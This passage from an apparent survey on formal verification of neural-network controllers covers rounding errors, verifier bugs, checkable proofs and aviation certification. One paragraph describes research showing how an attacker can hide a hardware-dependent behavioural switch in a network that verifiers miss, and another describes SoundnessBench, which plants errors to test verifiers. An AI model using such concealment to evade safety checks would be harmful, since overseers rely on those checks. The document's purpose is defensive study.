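Another option is to have one network estimate the aircraft's position from the image and a small controller act on the estimate. A verifier can prove the controller safe for any estimate within a fixed error limit, as in the crosswind example, while tests measure how often the estimates are that accurate. The result is only as strong as those tests. At 20 images per second, a network that exceeds the error limit once in 10,000 images does so about every eight minutes. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, because low sun can spoil hundreds of images in a row.

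### Real numbers and real hardware

Most proofs assume that the network computes with exact real numbers, but hardware stores a limited number of digits and rounds after almost every operation. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, show how even a tiny error can make a controller unsafe despite a correct proof. A robot that can't reverse is at distance $p$ from a wall. It chooses a speed $v$ towards the wall and keeps that speed for up to $T$ seconds. The rule $0 \le v \le p/T$ is provably safe with exact numbers. At the wall, the robot has to choose exactly zero, and any error that makes $v$ slightly positive causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't fix this, because the same error moves the robot a little closer at each step, even when it should be standing still.

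The rule itself is at fault, so no amount of training would help. Letting the robot reverse solves the problem. With $T = 1$, one of their controllers is

$$v = M - \frac{100}{p + 10}$$

With $M = 10$, the speed at the wall is exactly zero, which leaves no room for error. With $M = 9.5$, suppose the robot is at the wall but measures its distance as 0.25. It chooses a speed of about −0.256, and an error of 0.25 in carrying out the command changes this to −0.006, so the robot still moves away from the wall. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert prove that the version with $M = 9.5$ is safe for errors of up to 0.25 in both the measurement and the speed.

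The method first checks that, in every state, the safety rule allows at least one command that remains safe under the worst error. It then verifies the network with that error included. Finally, a program called Daisy generates fixed-point code, which stores each value with a set number of digits after the point, and proves that the code's rounding error stays within the allowed limit. For the robot, the limit is 0.25, which is loose enough for 17 bits per number. This code runs in 30 processor cycles, compared with 68 for a 32-bit version.

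The first step exposed a problem in the cruise-control rule from the earlier VerSAILLE work. That rule allows the car to come so close that only full braking is safe, which assumes the brakes deliver exactly full force. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the rule, proved the new version and verified the network against it. The table shows their results for this controller and three others. The last two networks advise pilots who were last told "do not climb" or "do not descend".

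| Controller | Hidden neurons | Proof with exact numbers | Proof with errors | Generating the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, any acceleration | 256 | 2.0 min | 9.3 min | 1.5 h |
| Cruise control, three choices | 256 | 1.0 min | 1.0 min | 2.0 h |
| Aircraft, "do not climb" | 270 | 18.9 min | 27.5 min | 1.7 h |
| Aircraft, "do not descend" | 270 | 15.8 min | 19.1 min | 1.8 h |

Including the errors made the proofs at most about five times slower, and the code only has to be generated once. Limited precision therefore looks like one of the easier gaps to close for small controllers. The proofs for the first cruise controller and the aircraft networks cover errors in the network's output, but not errors in the measurements it receives.

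Larger networks usually run in floating point, often on graphics processors, where the order of additions can vary between runs. That order can change the result. In standard double precision with downward rounding, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 if the two large numbers cancel first. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity show that an attacker can build such a sum into a network as a switch that changes its behaviour only on particular hardware. All the verifiers they tested missed behaviour hidden this way. Verifying in exact arithmetic doesn't help, because the deployed network rounds. A small controller running on one fixed processor in a fixed order avoids the variation between runs, but its rounding error still needs a bound.

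Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters for ordinary image classifiers. The certifier was formally verified and computed with exact fractions. For three normally trained networks, Murray found false certificates only for perturbations of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to matter in practice. Murray then added a constant of one million to the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic these changes almost cancel, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the huge intermediate values caused large rounding errors, and at least 24 of the 9,549 certificates became false. For a similarly altered network that classified colour photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

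Murray's solution is to bound the rounding error over the whole region and require the classifier's margin to exceed that bound as well. Certified training could do something similar for controllers by pushing the bound on the worst violation below a small negative number instead of to zero. Rounding errors smaller in magnitude than that number could then not break the specification.

A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 verification problems of this kind. In the basic setting, ESBMC gave 162 correct answers and no wrong ones, but ran out of time or memory on the other 750. CBMC gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that did not exist. Verifying the program would remove the gap between the model and the code,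 but the tools are not yet strong enough to rely on.

### Mistakes in verifiers

Verifiers are large programs with their own bugs. In 2020, *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* used rounding errors to show that two verifiers were unsound. In the 2023 verification competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every problem in a set of vision transformers, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of how Marabou used an external solver.

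That mistake was hard to notice because no other entrant had found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) provides a test for such cases. It uses 26 networks trained to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else, so that the usual searches for counterexamples miss the planted errors. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems must be wrong, though a verifier that passes the test may still have bugs. The test revealed bugs in Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, the verifier used for many of the results described so far.

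The competition's rules also discourage wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues explain that a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. If two verifiers disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof can escape the penalty if nobody finds one. Before 2026, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits within a small tolerance. One verifier could therefore prove a property and another refute it, with both answers counted as correct. A counterexample must now satisfy the input limits exactly. If its output breaks the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, it still earns points but can't overturn another verifier's proof.

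Even a verifier with no bugs can prove the wrong statement. The competition's original specification format had no precisely defined syntax, and each team wrote its own program to read it. These programs differed slightly in what they accepted. A new version of the format, released in 2026, has a formal grammar. Engineers can also make mistakes when they convert a trained network into the verifier's format. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong padding and changed data layouts among the errors that can leave a valid proof about a different network. In the stability proofs described earlier, a coding mistake by Wu, Clark and colleagues left 47% of the box unchecked.

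### Proofs that a second program can check

Verifying a whole verifier would be close to infeasible, according to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025). It is easier to make the verifier write down its proof and have a much smaller program check it. The two-neuron network from earlier shows what such a proof contains:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

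Suppose the claim is that $f$ stays below 1.1. The first neuron is always on, because $x + 1 \ge 0$ follows from $x \ge -1$. The verifier splits the second neuron into two cases. If it is off, then $x \le 0$, and a violation would mean $x + 1 \ge 1.1$. Adding these inequalities gives $1 \ge 1.1$, which is impossible. If it is on, $f$ is exactly 1, so a violation would again mean $1 \ge 1.1$. The written proof consists of the split and, for each case, the numbers by which to multiply the inequalities before adding them, so a checker only has to multiply and add.

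This works in general because of the Farkas lemma, a theorem stating that whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution, they can be multiplied by nonnegative numbers and added to give an obvious contradiction. The first checker with a formal proof of its own correctness uses this lemma to check Marabou's results. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) stores the multipliers as exact fractions, so rounding in the verifier can't lead the checker to accept a false proof. As *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, the result then depends on the checker, which is simple enough to verify formally.

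The proofs can be very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes them as trees that repeat the verifier's whole search and include any bounds it derived. After training, the stability proof for the lidar drone needed 2.7 billion subproblems, which would take 270 gigabytes to record at 100 bytes each. The drone's equations are also nonlinear, so linear inequalities alone would not be enough for the proof.

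TorchLean is designed to bring the network, its bounds and the proof together in Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs. On 30 digit-classification problems, the methods that ran inside Lean proved 6 safe, while an unchecked α-CROWN program proved 13. For speed, these Lean runs used ordinary floating-point numbers, which Lean's proof-checking core can't reason about directly, so the results still depend on trusting that arithmetic. One short round of training to correct a controller and its Lyapunov function took 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with precisely defined 32-bit arithmetic, about 80,000 times as long. It makes more sense to train with fast, unverified software and check only the final result.

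Daggitt and colleagues address the closed loop, proving the crosswind car safe for unlimited time in four proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical argument. The safety proof for the dosing device took about 1,200 lines in one of them, Rocq. Both proofs assume that the network meets its specification and rely on an external verifier to establish this. Another of the four assistants, Imandra, already has a verified checker for Marabou's proofs, which they hope to connect to the control proof. Imandra could then check both the control argument and the network proof, but the plant model and the sensors would still need other evidence.

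Murray's work has a similar gap. The theory has a machine-checked proof in Rocq, but the program that issues certificates is separate Python code with no such proof.

### What aviation certification asks for

Aviation regulators approve software based on written evidence about how engineers developed it. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the main demands. Engineers must document what the software should do, link its behaviour to those requirements, and test that it meets each one. They must also show what happens when equipment fails or sensors return bad data.

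Trained weights fit this process poorly. In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a line of code to a requirement, but no requirement explains why a particular weight is 0.37 rather than 0.36. Retraining can also change the network's behaviour everywhere, so much of the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

Test coverage loses much of its value too. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, tests of the most critical code must exercise every decision and show that each condition in it can affect the result. This can reveal code that serves no requirement. But the code that runs a ReLU network is a short loop of multiplications, additions and one comparison, so a few tests can cover all of it while exercising only a tiny fraction of the neurons' possible on-off patterns.

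Random testing of the network can't easily fill this gap. For large aircraft, regulators expect failures that could destroy the aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure.

A formal specification can supply some of what is missing. The cruise-control rule, for example, is a written requirement that a verifier can check for the whole network, and engineers can repeat the check after retraining. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already allows formal analysis to replace some tests if the method is sound. But proofs can't show that the requirements are complete. A collision-avoidance network could meet a safety rule and still give so many needless warnings that pilots start to ignore them.

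According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) are still developing guidance for machine learning. They are adapting existing safety principles, with attention to data quality, validation, human oversight and monitoring after deployment. The outlet says AI has so far had only supporting roles in commercial aviation, and it expects manufacturers to seek approval first for narrow functions that they can verify thoroughly. Small controllers with formal proofs would suit that approach, but a proof would be only part of the evidence.

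Standards in other industries differ in how they treat neural networks. Fink and colleagues report that IEC 61511, the safety standard for industrial processes, doesn't cover their use in safety functions. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 addresses machine learning and recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, as do two general documents, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. In the recommended process, a safety engineer sets requirements from a risk analysis, a control engineer turns them into limits on the machine's behaviour, and a formal methods specialist translates those limits into a form that a verifier can read. Fink and colleagues say that misunderstandings are common because the three fields use different terms, so the group often has to repeat the process before the specification is right.

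### One collision-avoidance system, item by item

The aircraft networks in the table above are among the most realistic controllers with a proof. They belong to a system meant to prevent two aircraft from coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other at the same time. The following list combines the results of Teuber, Lohar and Beckert with the earlier VerSAILLE proofs.

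| Item | What the proofs cover or assume | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | relative height, own vertical speed, time until the aircraft are close horizontally | part of the proof |
| Operating region | relative heights up to 8,000 feet either way | part of the proof |
| Network size | six layers of 45 neurons | proved for two of eight networks |
| Arithmetic | fixed point, 42 bits | error bound proved |
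| Safety rule | defines which advice is safe | proved for the model |
| Intruder | flies level | the two networks are unsafe if it climbs or descends |
| Full set of eight networks | each handles one previous advisory | unsafe |
| Height sensors | exact readings | tests needed |
| Pilot and aircraft | respond to advice as modelled | simulator and flight tests needed |
| Verification software | correct | no independently checkable proof |

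The proofs cover the network's size, operating region and arithmetic, but the system is still unsafe because it also uses the six networks that failed. Retraining them might fix this, but covering an intruder that is climbing or descending adds its vertical speed as another variable.

Sensor error is also a serious problem. Older aircraft transponders report height in steps of 100 feet, so each reading can be off by 50 feet even if the altimeter is perfect. If both aircraft have such transponders, the measured difference in height can be wrong by 100 feet, which is the entire vertical separation the system has to maintain. To guarantee 100 feet of actual separation, the network would have to keep the measured separation above 200 feet. The method of Teuber, Lohar and Beckert can include sensor errors, but with an error this large, fewer encounters would have provably safe advice.

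The software row lists a single assumption, but the proofs depend on several programs. KeYmaera X checks the safety rule using Mathematica. The network verifier relies on two logic solvers and nnenum, another verifier. Daisy bounds the rounding error, and a commercial tool turns the resulting code into a circuit. A fault in any of them could invalidate the guarantee.
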